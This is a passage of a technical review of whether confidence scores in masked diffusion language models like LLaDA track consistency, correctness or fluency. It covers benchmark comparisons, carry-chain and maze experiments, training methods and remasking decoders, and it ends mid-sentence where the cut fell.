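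The way the researchers computed the score could explain much of that contrast. In the final pass, LLaDA scores an answer that is already in its input, and it gives even false answers a confidence of 86.6%. Qwen has to predict the answer from the question, and it gives the true answer only 31.3%. LLaDA may therefore be partly copying its input, which would hide its uncertainty about facts. Leave-one-out scores for the same pairs would test this.

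The equations are also a narrow test of consistency. Each contains three neighbouring numbers and no surrounding solution, so a model that can do the arithmetic will pass. The experiment does not show how the score responds to a contradiction between steps, such as 18 changing to 12 in the answer about violins and guitars.

### Maths, trivia and logic

LLaDA's AUROC was 0.826 on GSM8K and 0.533 on TriviaQA, which fits the idea that the score works best where answers have strong internal constraints. However, fluent wrong answers can't fully explain the failure on trivia, because Qwen's and Llama 3.1's wrong answers can be just as fluent, yet their AUROCs on TriviaQA were 0.850 and 0.839. The tasks also differ in format, since the maths prompts asked for step-by-step solutions and the trivia prompts for direct answers of up to 64 tokens.

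Other ways of measuring confidence give different results. The table shows AUROC for LLaDA-8B in three studies. *Reasoning on the Manifold* and Yadav and colleagues both measure confidence at commit time. The figures with typos come from small calibration sets.

| Task | Li and colleagues | *Reasoning on the Manifold* | Yadav and colleagues, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.826 | 0.753 | 0.619 |
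| MATH | 0.836 | 0.713 | – |
| SVAMP | 0.680 | – | 0.549 |
| TriviaQA | 0.533 | – | 0.685 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | – | 0.550 | 0.451 |
| GPQA (science) | – | 0.482 | – |

The middle column supports the contrast between maths and knowledge. In the last column, trivia does better than both maths tasks. This isn't clear evidence of a reversal, because typos may affect the tasks differently, but it suggests that the poor result on trivia is partly due to the final-pass score.

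*Reasoning on the Manifold* reports AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.528 for confidence on two sets of programming problems, even though programs have to satisfy strict constraints, which should make code a good case for the hypothesis. LLaDA's AUROC drops to 0.690 on GSM-Hard, which should also be a good case because its larger numbers should produce more false sums. One could defend the hypothesis by arguing that LLaDA can't detect false sums when the numbers are large, but then the score tracks only the contradictions that the model can detect.

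The results on logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that mean confidence tracks consistency. In one task, the model has to put three objects in order from a few clues, and a wrong order contradicts at least one clue. LLaDA got 86.8% right with a mean confidence of 98.7%, but its confidence was only 0.08 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. On questions about dates, accuracy was 68.4%, mean confidence was 97.1%, and the gap was 0.07 points.

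In the third task, which has a reported accuracy of 0%, the model has to decide whether expressions such as "not True and True" are true or false. Guessing would get about half right, so a score of 0% supports the suspicion of a formatting or scoring failure. The reported gap of −97.79 points is just the mean confidence with a minus sign, because the model gave no right answers to compare. This task should be left out of the argument.

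Li and colleagues explain the weak results on both logic and trivia by saying that a wrong answer can still be fluent. But a logic puzzle has the kind of constraints that are supposed to make the score informative. If the evidence that a task's errors are fluent is that the score ranks its answers poorly, no result could refute the hypothesis. A fair test would require classifying the errors before looking at the scores. The length of the answer would also matter, since a single option letter can contradict the prompt but not itself.

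### Does the signal appear late in generation?

Li and colleagues scored answers at single generation steps, and the scores from late steps ranked the answers slightly better than those from early steps. They interpret this to mean that the signal emerges when the model has to commit to tokens that fit together across the whole answer.

A simpler explanation is that the later scores average over more of the answer, including more of the tokens that decide whether it is right. They would predict correctness better even if consistency played no role. In the paper's two example traces, confidence dips around the arithmetic steps of a maths problem, with a mean of 0.93, and stays flat at about 0.99 on a factual question. The maths example can't be typical of these step scores, because their average over GSM8K was about 0.999.

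*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) instead tracks the final-answer positions while they are still masked. With LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, the most probable tokens at these positions changed 32 times on average when the answer was right and 51 times when it was wrong. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, the figures were 1.8 and 4.3. Right answers also had higher confidence at these positions throughout decoding.

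At the start of decoding, the model has written hardly any of its solution, so a difference in confidence that early is more likely to reflect how difficult the question is for the model than how consistent the answer is. The difference also appears on knowledge questions, so it isn't specific to maths.

### How far can one contradiction move the mean?

Li and colleagues don't calculate how much a contradiction would lower the score of a whole answer. The estimate below is an inference from their published figures. If $k$ of an answer's $m$ tokens each lose $d$ points of confidence, the mean falls by

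$$\Delta=\frac{k\,d}{m}.$$

In a 200-token answer, one token that loses 28 points of confidence lowers the mean by 0.14 points. Right and wrong answers on GSM8K differ by 9.7 points in mean confidence. About 69 tokens, or a third of the answer, would each have to lose 28 points to produce that difference.

The 28 points may understate the effect on a single token. Qwen's 57% for false sums is surprisingly high, which suggests that the averages include tokens shared by the true and false versions, such as a space or a digit. But even the largest possible drop for one token, 100 points, would lower the mean by only 0.5 points, so about 19 tokens would have to go from certainty to zero to produce the gap. LLaDA's answers averaged about 199 words, and numbers and longer words often take several tokens, so one token probably affects the mean of a real answer even less.

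An early error could also lower confidence in the tokens after it. If 40 of the 200 tokens are digits and each loses 28 points, the mean falls by 5.6 points, a little over half the gap. The actual drop could be smaller, because errors can fit one another, as in the additions that Kim and No studied, and a wrong number that fits its neighbours need not lose any confidence.

In the confidence buckets that Li and colleagues published for temperature scaling, four-fifths of the scores are above 0.957, so any two of them differ by less than 0.043. The lowest fifth averages roughly 0.80.

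Suppose that every answer in the lowest fifth is wrong and scores 0.80, and that every other answer scores 0.976 whether it is right or wrong. The gap between right and wrong answers would be 9.5 points, almost the same as the real one. So a minority of very low scores could produce nearly the whole gap, even if the score didn't distinguish right from wrong among the other 80% of answers.

The real data can't be quite that extreme, because the AUROC would then be 0.77 instead of 0.826. Some of the ranking must come from small differences higher up. A single contradiction could contribute to those, since a shift of 0.14 percentage points is about a fifth of the width of the middle bucket (0.971 to 0.979). But a 200-token answer at 0.80 has lost the equivalent of 35 fully confident tokens compared with one at 0.976, far more than one bad step would explain.

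### What else could lower the score?

The high AUROC may be due to garbled text, which would lower the confidence of many tokens at once. The results of Yadav and colleagues fit this explanation. On clean GSM8K prompts, all of LLaDA's wrong answers scored above 0.95, and the score ranked answers less well. However, they used a commit-time score, which could also explain why there were no very low scores.

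Truncation is a less convincing explanation. Answers that ran into the 512-token limit should be among the longest, but the score was best at ranking answers in the shortest third, where none had more than 155 words. Truncation may still have played a part in the longest third, where only 50% of answers were right, compared with about 69% in the other two groups. The shortest answer had nine words, hardly enough for a step-by-step solution, so some outputs may have broken off early for other reasons. On prompts with typos, Yadav and colleagues found that answer length alone had an AUROC of just 0.535.

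Difficulty is harder to rule out. If the score ranks answers mainly by being lower on hard questions, confidence should help much less when all the answers are to the same question. *Reasoning on the Manifold* reports accuracies that allow this comparison for LLaDA-8B:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 70.5% | 24.4% |
| Most confident of 3 | 70.7% | 23.8% |
| Most confident of 10 | 71.1% | 23.8% |
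| Majority vote of 10 | 79.4% | 28.2% |

The majority vote shows that the ten answers often included a right one, but selecting by confidence rarely picked it. Across questions, however, the paper's confidence score had an AUROC of 0.753 on GSM8K. Much of that ranking therefore seems to come from differences between questions. Li and colleagues split the problems into easier and harder groups, but this can't rule out that explanation, because they split them by counting arithmetic signs, which leaves plenty of variation in difficulty within each group.

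Some evidence links uncertainty to errors even when the question stays the same. He and colleagues tried 16 masking patterns on each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong outcomes. They ranked the patterns by the model's total uncertainty about the tokens upstream of the answer. For LLaDA, the five most uncertain patterns had error rates 24 to 29 percentage points higher than the five least uncertain, and for Dream the difference was 17 to 30 points. But the patterns also differed in how far the masks were from the answer, and this uncertainty isn't the score of a finished text.

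In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied finished programs by DiffuCoder-7B, a masked diffusion model for code. They compared attempts at the same problem, using only problems where some attempts passed the tests and others failed. A score based on the average entropy of the finished program's tokens distinguished passing from failing attempts with an AUROC of 0.838. Because the comparisons were within each problem, difficulty can't explain this result, but it rests on only 95 programs for 19 problems.

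The result isn't clear evidence for consistency either. Miglani and colleagues also scored each program with all of its positions masked, so the model predicted every token from the prompt alone and couldn't detect contradictions between lines. The AUROC was still 0.798. Most of the ranking could therefore come from how likely each token is given the problem. Including the rest of the program as context raised the AUROC by only 0.04, in a very small sample.

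An autoregressive model may also be confident in an answer because the text is fluent and predictable. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) generated ten solutions per question and picked the one the model was most confident in. They then recomputed the confidence after breaking the links between the steps. In one version, the model scored each step without seeing the others. In another, it couldn't see the question either. In a third, the steps were in random order. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over five benchmarks and three measures of confidence.

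| Model | Original | Steps isolated | Question also hidden | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.4% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 34.6% |

Kim and Kim conclude that these measures mostly capture fluency and are largely insensitive to logical structure. That is a little too strong. On GPQA-Diamond's difficult science questions, isolating the steps lowered Qwen's accuracy from 52.0% to 45.5%. And where picking by confidence is hardly better than picking at random, breaking the links between steps can't lower accuracy much. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a masked diffusion model, though it would be easy to shuffle the steps of LLaDA's solutions and score them again.

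### Has anyone checked for contradictions directly?

No published study seems to have labelled the contradictions in a masked diffusion model's answers and compared those labels with mean confidence. The closest evidence is four examples in *Reasoning on the Manifold*, all with correct final answers but faulty reasoning. One solution contains "5 − 12 = 5/3 = 2". Another changes 96 potatoes to 99 and back again. Their average confidence was 0.82, which the paper describes as high. But it gives no average for sound solutions for comparison, and on GSM8K a final-pass score of 0.82 would be in the lowest fifth. Even with that average, four selected examples couldn't establish whether mean confidence tracks consistency.

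Yadav and colleagues tested a related idea they call "consistency without fidelity". They suggest that LLaDA turns a question with typos into a coherent but different question and then solves that one consistently, which would explain why it remains confident. To check, they took the questions the model had got wrong, asked it to rewrite each one without the typos, and had it solve the rewritten version.

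LLaDA repeated its original wrong answer 27% of the time, found the right one 23% of the time, and arrived at something else in the other half of cases. If most of the errors were faithful solutions to a misread question, we would expect more repeats, although the rewriting may have introduced new errors. Llama 3 8B had almost the same rates on its confident errors. LLaDA was more confident overall, averaging 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on right ones, compared with 0.887 and 0.901 for Llama. This shows that LLaDA is confident when it is wrong, but not that its wrong solutions were consistent, because the researchers didn't check them for contradictions.

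### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would need matched answers to the same question, some of which contradict themselves, and it would have to vary correctness separately. The violins and guitars give one such set, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores:

| Solution | If the score tracks consistency | If it tracks correctness | If it tracks fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
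| 4 strings per violin; 8 + 18 = 26 | High | High | High |
| 5 strings per violin; 10 + 18 = 28 | High | Low | High |
| 4 strings per violin; 18 becomes 12; 8 + 12 = 20 | Low | Low | High |
| 4 strings per violin; 3 × 6 = 16; "so there are 26" | Low | High | High |

With several hundred such sets, the second and fourth rows would separate consistency from correctness. Difficulty, derailed text and truncation couldn't affect the result, because every version answers the same question in a complete and readable form. The researchers would also need versions with harmless wording changes. If replacing "so" with "therefore" moves the mean by more than 0.14 points, a real response to contradictions would be too small to use.

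Miglani and colleagues showed that this kind of test is feasible for code. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and kept the versions that still compiled. A simple classifier that reads DiffuCoder's internal activations separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 programs and 0.692 on another 334. The activations therefore carry some information about single-symbol errors. Researchers could compare the model's mean confidence on the same passing and failing versions to measure how much of that information it reflects.

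Edited text isn't the model's own, so a second test should use answers the model generated. Annotators who can't see the scores would mark the contradictions in several answers to each question. Among answers that reach the same final result, one could then compare the scores of those with and without contradictions.

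## When does a model commit confidently to tokens that do not fit together?

Confidence decoding can be very good at producing consistent answers. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, it raised the share of Sudoku puzzles a small model solved from under 7% to almost 90%, but only when the model ranked cells by margin instead of top probability. On harder puzzles, which require trial and error or strategies missing from the training data, the model solved 3.62% in random order, 9.44% by top probability and 49.88% by margin. An autoregressive model seven times as large, trained on a good order for filling the cells, solved 32.57% of these harder puzzles.

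On other problems, the same procedure commits a wrong token early with high confidence, then builds the rest of the answer around it. Kim and No call this the confidence shortcut. Their models committed one token at a time, so the cause is not parallel decoding, which can commit tokens that each have high confidence but cannot occur together.

### Why easy-first filling works on Sudoku

If a Sudoku row already contains the digits 1 to 8, the last cell must be 9. Writing the 9 rules out that digit elsewhere in the same column and box, which may leave another cell with only one candidate, and so on. A model that fills its most confident cells first will therefore tend to fill cells whose digits are already determined by the ones on the board.

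Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, showed that a model's accuracy at Sudoku depends on which cells are visible, not just how many. They had LLaDA predict one cell of a 4×4 Sudoku while seven other chosen cells showed their correct digits. Its error rate was 1.0% when those seven cells shared a row, column or box with the target, and 60.2% when they were elsewhere in the grid.

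A trained model is good at some masked predictions and bad at others, and a good unmasking order avoids the bad ones. Confidence is a useful guide to that order as long as the model is unsure about a token whenever something the token depends on is undecided. Kim and No looked for tasks where the model is confident about such tokens anyway.

### A carry from three columns away

Take the sum 2437 + 3565.

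| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Second number | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Column total | 5 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answer | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer with the shortcut | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Working from the right, 7 + 5 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens add up to 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. We do the same for the hundreds. The thousands add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

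A column that totals 8 or less never sends a carry to the left, and a column that totals 10 or more always does. A column that totals exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. A run of columns that each total 9 therefore forms a carry chain. The column just to the left of the run, here the thousands, is the chain head, and its digit depends on the units column, three places away.

Now suppose the model fills the thousands first. It has to predict whether a carry arrives, and Kim and No found that their models used a local rule. The model predicts no carry if the head's own column totals 8 or less, and a carry if it totals 10 or more. Here the rule gives 5. The model then fills in the other digits correctly, and its answer is 5002.

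The 5 looks right in its own column, but it contradicts the 0 beside it. The digits 4 and 5 can produce a 0 only if a carry came in, which means a carry also went out. When the model starts with the lowest digit, it never needs information from more than one column back, because the two digits being added and the answer digit in one column always determine whether the next column receives a carry.

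High confidence in such a digit is understandable because long chains are rare. With random digits, one column in ten totals 9, so the chance that all $w$ columns below a given position total 9 is $10^{-w}$. A model that looks eight columns down would need to look further in fewer than one in a million 32-digit additions. Its confidence could be almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary additions and still be far too high on the rare long chains.

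Kim and No trained models with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 random 32-digit additions, which almost certainly included no chains of eight or more columns. With confidence decoding, the models got every digit right in at least 99.9% of ordinary additions. Kim and No then built test sets with long chains. On chains of at least 28 columns, the model trained with ordinary random masking scored 99.2% with confidence decoding and 100% when it started from the lowest digit.

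They also tested LLaDA-8B Base, the version of LLaDA without instruction training, with four worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers with every digit right, out of 200 additions per column.

| Order | Ordinary | Chain of 4 | Chain of 8 | Chain of 20 | Chain of 24 | Chain of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
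| Lowest digit first | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Random | 95.0 | 87.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 |

With chains of 28, confidence decoding failed on 17 of the 200 additions (8.5%), while decoding from the lowest digit never failed. The chain head was wrong in 15 of the 17 failures. These wrong digits had an average probability of 0.96, and on average the model committed them while 51% of the chain was still masked. The failure rate doesn't rise steadily with chain length, and it is highest, at 13%, for chains of eight. Confidence decoding is still a decent heuristic and does far better than decoding in a random order.

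This weakness would barely lower the mean. If the wrong digit had a confidence of 0.96 and the other 32 digits each had a confidence of 1, the commit-time score would be 0.9988. A correct answer with two slightly uncertain digits could easily score lower.

### Training that favours confident positions

Random masking trains a model on many half-finished texts, most of which confidence decoding would never produce. Two training methods focus on the texts it is more likely to produce. PUMA, from *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026), starts with a fully masked answer and reveals the correct tokens in order of the model's confidence. The model trains on the partial answers this produces.

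PAPL, from *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025), keeps random masking but gives more weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. In the form that Kim and No used, it multiplies the loss at masked position $i$ by

$$1+\alpha\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in M}p_j},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct token, $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose two tokens are masked, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With $\alpha=5$, their losses count 5.5 and 1.5 times.

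Models trained with PUMA learned ordinary additions about ten times as fast as those trained with random masking. PAPL's developers report that it raised the share of HumanEval programming problems solved at the first attempt from 18.5% to 20.8%. But on long carry chains, both methods made the shortcut problem worse. The table shows the percentage of additions that each small model got completely right.

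| Minimum chain length | Random masking, by confidence | PUMA, by confidence | PAPL, by confidence | PUMA, lowest digit first | PAPL, lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8 | 86.8 | 91.4 | 100 | 94.2 |
| 12 | 99.6 | 86.4 | 61.8 | 100 | 72.4 |
| 20 | 98.4 | 82.6 | 46.2 | 100 | 58.0 |
| 28 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 2.6 | 100 | 3.0 |

PUMA's error rate on the longest chains was 9.2%, compared with 0.8% for random masking. Its model can still do the arithmetic, since it makes no mistakes when it starts from the lowest digit. The model errs because it commits some digits too early. In a pooled set of 2,281 additions, it committed the chain head before any digit of the chain in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random masking.

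All 751 of these early commitments followed the local rule. The digit was right in all 441 cases where the rule's assumption about the carry held and wrong in all 310 cases where it didn't. This is clear evidence that the confidence was based on the local rule. In the small models' failures, wrong digits had an average probability of 0.997.

Making the model bigger didn't solve the problem. Increasing PUMA's parameters 26-fold raised its score from 86.8% to 98.8% on the set that included the shortest chains, but lowered it from 90.8% to 73.0% on the longest. Repeated sampling helped only slowly. Even with 128 attempts and an oracle to pick any correct answer, PUMA reached 98.3%, still below what random masking achieved in one attempt.

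PAPL's failure is different, because a better order doesn't fix it. Kim and No argue that the method trains too little on the difficult, deeply dependent tokens. That may be part of the explanation, but the results above come from $\alpha=1$, where the most favoured token in a text counts at most twice as much as any other. It is surprising that such a mild preference ruins the model. With $\alpha=5$, which they used on the other tasks, PAPL solved almost none of the long-chain additions in either order.

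### Mazes and errors that support each other

In the addition example, one digit is wrong and the others are correct. In Kim and No's mazes, errors come in groups. The model receives a maze on a 21×21 grid with a start and a goal, and it labels every open cell as on or off the path between them. Dead-end filling, a standard way to solve mazes, gives a safe order for labeling the cells. It rules out any dead end that is neither the start nor the goal, because such a cell can't be on the path. This may turn the next cell into a dead end, and the process repeats until only the path remains.

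The table shows the percentage of mazes with every cell right, among mazes whose path has a stretch of at least 30 or 60 cells without a junction.

| Longest stretch and method | Random masking | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30, by confidence | 99.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| At least 30, dead-end order | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |
| At least 60, by confidence | 93.0 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| At least 60, after leave-one-out repair | 93.0 | 68.5 | 56.0 |
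| At least 60, dead-end order | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |

Kim and No examined 394 failures. In every one, the wrong cells formed a single unbroken line, one cell wide, and 96% of wrong cells had exactly two wrong neighbours. PUMA and PAPL mostly erased part of the true path, disconnecting the start from the goal. The few failures after random masking more often added a false path. In either case, the model labels each cell to agree with the neighbours it has already committed, so one early mistake spreads along the corridor.

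Leave-one-out repair tries to fix a finished answer. For additions, it works like this:

1. Mask each digit in turn and note the probability of the digit that was there. This takes 33 model calls.
2. Take the digit with the lowest probability and let the model predict it again.
3. If the digit changes, start over with the new answer. If it stays the same, stop.

Masking the 5 in 5002 leaves the correct 0 beside it. That 0 shows that its column produced a carry, so the model can replace the 5 with a 6. On the longest carry chains, masking and replacing digits in this way raised PUMA's accuracy from 90.1% to 99.9%.

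In the maze, the same procedure achieved almost nothing. When the repair masks one cell in the middle of an erased stretch, the cells on both sides are still labelled "off the path". Given those neighbours, "off the path" is the correct prediction for a corridor cell, so the model restores the error. The labels visibly clash only at the ends of the stretch, and correcting one end cell moves the clash along by one cell.

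A leave-one-out score would have the same blind spot.

### Where confidence decoding did well

Kim and No tested three more tasks. In ListOps, the model has to give the value of every operation in a nested expression, such as the maximum of a minimum. In their version of Countdown, it has to give three calculations that turn four given numbers into a target. For Sudoku, they report the share of blank cells the model fills correctly. All figures are percentages under confidence decoding.

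| Task | Random masking | PAPL | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps, three levels | 42.6 | 30.2 | 20.6 |
| ListOps, five levels | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown, all puzzles | 51.8 | 52.5 | 29.4 |
| Countdown, at most 3 solutions | 18.2 | 17.3 | 21.1 |
| Countdown, at least 11 solutions | 97.3 | 98.1 | 33.1 |
| Sudoku, all puzzles | 62.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| Sudoku, hardest 1% | 35.7 | 37.2 | 60.9 |

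The clear success is Sudoku, where PUMA did best at every level of difficulty and confidence decoding did better than orders that Kim and No took from Sudoku-solving programs. PUMA's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 63.1% when it filled cells in a solver's order rather than by confidence. However, these figures are the percentage of cells filled correctly, and one wrong cell is enough to make a grid inconsistent.

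The ListOps and Countdown results are weaker evidence about the shortcut. Evaluating the inner ListOps expressions first barely helped, which suggests that these small models never learned the deeper calculations properly. On Countdown, PUMA fell far behind the other two methods on the puzzles with the most solutions but not on those with the fewest, the opposite of what we would expect if tight constraints caused the trouble. When Kim and No revealed half of a correct solution, every model completed at least 98% of the puzzles. They conclude that PUMA's training covered too few of the partial equations the model needed to get started. Confidence decoding made little difference to this problem. With random masking, the model solved 51.8% of the puzzles in order of confidence and 48.8% in random order.

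### Does this happen in ordinary maths answers?

Apart from LLaDA's additions, all of Kim and No's evidence comes from models with fewer than 20 million parameters and from tasks with a known order. Berrayana and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which someone buys three pairs of shorts at \$16.50, three pairs of trousers at \$22.50 and three pairs of shoes at \$42. With confidence decoding, the model committed the subtotals before writing the numbers to multiply. It got 49 and 67 instead of 49.50 and 67.50, so its total was 242 instead of 243.

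That total is exactly 49 + 67 + 126, so the last step is consistent with the incorrect subtotals. The contradiction is earlier, between the subtotals and the prices. When the researchers prevented the model from filling in a result before its operands, it produced the correct total, 243.

They also compared reveal orders on whole benchmarks with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, committing one token per step.

| Benchmark | Most confident first (%) | Left to right (%) |
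|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.8 | 77.0 |
| MATH500 | 27.2 | 37.0 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 36.6 |
| MBPP | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| Trip planning | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Sudoku (cells) | 39.6 | 21.7 |
| Countdown | 36.3 | 32.4 |

In a written solution, the operands normally come before the result, so decoding from left to right roughly follows the reasoning. The puzzles have no such order, and decoding by confidence does better on them. These runs let the model fill any position in the answer at any time, but most LLaDA-style decoders work from left to right in blocks of about 32 tokens, which limits how early the model can commit to a final result.

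A model is particularly prone to commit confidently to tokens that don't fit together near the end of an answer. He et al. found that confidence is high near both ends of the masked answer. They attribute the high confidence at the end to familiar formatting, not to a result the model has worked out. *HiLo-RD* (2026) examines 155 questions that a model got wrong with room for 512 tokens and right with room for 1,024. With 512 tokens, the model committed to part of the answer near the end before completing the reasoning leading up to it. Delaying that commitment corrected some answers without any extra space. The study selected these questions because the model got them right only with more room, so they don't show how common the problem is.

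Telling the model to reason doesn't necessarily help. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, explicitly instructing LLaDA-style models to reason made them commit the answer before the reasoning more often when the decoder could fill positions in any order. The effect also depended on the model, the task and the answer format.

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence on the other side. It tested models on calculating a formula from a few numbers hidden in a long text. When the models had to write the answer before the reasoning, the accuracy of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.8% to 29.4%, while LLaDA-8B's fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%. LLaDA could leave the answer masked while it filled in the reasoning below it.

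LLaDA committed confidently to tokens that did not fit together mainly when the answer was hard. It committed the result of $X+Y+Z$ after about 10 of its 256 steps, $(X+Y)\times Z$ after 63, and $(X-Y\times Z)\times W$ after 203. Confidence decoding thus delayed the tokens that needed more work, as it should. But LLaDA still solved only one of the 109 problems with the hardest formula.

On $X+Y-Z$, LLaDA committed the answer after about 13 steps, and accuracy levelled off at around 55%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer looked about as easy as the numbers it depended on, so confidence couldn't ensure that the model committed those numbers first. As in the addition, confidence keeps the model from answering too early only if the answer looks difficult.

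### Can confidence find the errors afterwards?

A decoder could commit tokens early and correct them later if low confidence identified the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, tested this on 4×4 Sudokus with a LLaDA-8B-Instruct model they had trained on such puzzles. Confidence distinguished wrong cells from right ones with an AUROC of 0.685. A simple classifier on the model's internal activations reached 0.838, so the activations contained information about errors that the confidence scores did not.

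They then masked a single wrong digit and kept everything else. The model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 0.869. When they waited until sixteen steps after the model had committed the digit, the average was 0.962, presumably because the model had by then written more text that agreed with the digit.

The model repaired few failed puzzles even when the researchers used the answer key to locate its errors. They reopened every wrong cell in 77 failed puzzles, and the model repaired 6 of the puzzles. When they also reopened the reasoning written after the first error, it repaired 13.

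Several decoders remask low-confidence tokens without needing further training. WINO, for example, regularly estimates the leave-one-out probability of each committed token and remasks any token whose estimate falls below a threshold. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared WINO and two similar methods, Saber and COVER, with a decoder that commits tokens above a confidence threshold and never remasks them. The comparison used LLaDA and Dream on two maths and two programming benchmarks.

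With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, WINO's best accuracy was on average only 0.4 percentage points higher than the simple decoder's on LLaDA and 0.5 points higher on Dream. Neither Saber nor COVER brought a meaningful improvement. With blocks of 128 tokens, WINO gained 1.3 and 1.5 points, but it still did worse than the simple decoder with blocks of 32. Remasking helped more, adding about 3.2 points, when a different decoder chose partly at random which positions to fill and so made more mistakes to fix.

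The gains are small mainly because the model usually puts the same token back. It did so for about 75% to 90% of the tokens WINO remasked on LLaDA and 80% to 95% on Dream. Choosing tokens by exact leave-one-out probabilities did no better, so WINO's choice of tokens wasn't the problem. Choosing them by their confidence while visible, which is what the final-pass score uses, did no better than never remasking.

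When Frković and colleagues also remasked some neighbouring tokens, the model didn't change its choice any more often. This counts against the idea that errors generally persist because the surrounding tokens support them, as happened in the maze. However, a token that falls below WINO's threshold isn't necessarily wrong, and the model restored tokens about as often in correct answers as in incorrect ones. Many of them may have been valid words that were hard to guess. Oh and colleagues ran a better test by reopening tokens they knew to be wrong, and found that the wider context made some difference.

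Different training can make confidence better at separating wrong tokens from correct ones. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares a standard masked diffusion model with one also trained on texts containing random wrong tokens. When a tenth of the digits in a Sudoku grid were corrupted, the standard model's average confidence was about 8 times higher on clean digits than on corrupted ones, while the other model's was more than 10,000 times higher. These errors were random, though, and a model's own mistakes tend to be much more plausible.

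Models with a built-in correction stage, such as LLaDA2.1, also seem to do better when the decoder masks low-probability tokens and predicts them again than when it replaces them immediately, according to *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026).

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, instead train a separate quality score for every visible token. Their method, PRISM, adds a small component to an existing model and trains it as follows:

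1. Mask part of a real text.
2. Let the model fill one of the masked positions, $i$, to give a partly filled text $y$.
3. Label the new token 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Train the component to predict this label from $y$, with the new token visible.

For a given $y$ and $i$, the best possible prediction is the average label. This is the probability that the original token was $y_i$, given everything else that is visible:

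$$g_i(y)=\Pr(x_i=y_i\mid y_{\setminus i}).$$

The target is therefore a leave-one-out probability, but one call gives it for every visible token. The target also refers to the real texts, so in theory an imperfect model can still learn a perfect score.

Remasking by this score raised LLaDA-8B-Instruct's accuracy on HumanEval from 34.1% to 39.0% with 512 steps and from 36.6% to 42.7% with 1,024. Remasking tokens at random did almost as well with 1,024 steps, reaching 42.5%, but reached only 34.8% with 512. The score worked well on local faults, and remasking by it corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors. On Kim and No's longest carry chains, it raised PUMA's accuracy from 90.1% to 95.1%.

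Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score for single positions can't fully capture global errors such as faulty reasoning. In the maze, for example, even a perfect value of $g_i$ would be high for a wrong cell between two other wrong cells.

### What the failures have in common

The clearest failures occur when a token depends on something far away in the problem. Distance alone doesn't cause them, since the small model with random masking solved over 99% of the longest additions. It almost always committed to digits only after part of the chain was visible. Committing early doesn't always cause errors either, because PUMA's early digits were right whenever the local rule happened to match the carry.

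For a model to make this error confidently, the local rule must also be reliable in training. If the rule often failed, the model would learn to give the token low confidence, and confidence decoding would postpone it, as it did with LLaDA's harder formulas. A rule that almost always works produces high confidence even when it fails. Because these failures are rare, they are hard to see in average accuracy or average calibration.

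Whether a later check can find the contradiction depends on the surrounding tokens. The wrong digit in 5002 is next to correct digits, so masking it exposes the error. The erased path in a maze and the wrong total of 242 are consistent with other errors nearby, so masking them may not. A commit-time score can miss both kinds of error, because the model may commit the wrong token before writing anything that contradicts it.

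## What can raise the mean without making the answer more coherent?

Some tokens are easy to predict whatever the rest of the answer contains, and they can raise the mean. Some decoders generate several versions of an answer and keep the most confident one, which also raises the mean.

### Padding after the answer

When an answer is shorter than the row of masks, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens. These are very easy to predict because text almost never resumes after the first one.

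In this invented example, two answers each have 256 positions.

| | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 40 | 240 |
| Mean confidence of the text | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| End-of-text tokens, at 0.999 each | 216 | 16 |
| Mean over all positions | 0.968 | 0.953 |

The weak answer gets the higher mean. The geometric mean doesn't help, since it gives 0.965 and 0.953 if confidence is even within each text. If a share $s$ of the positions holds text with a mean confidence of $a$, and the padding is close to 1, then

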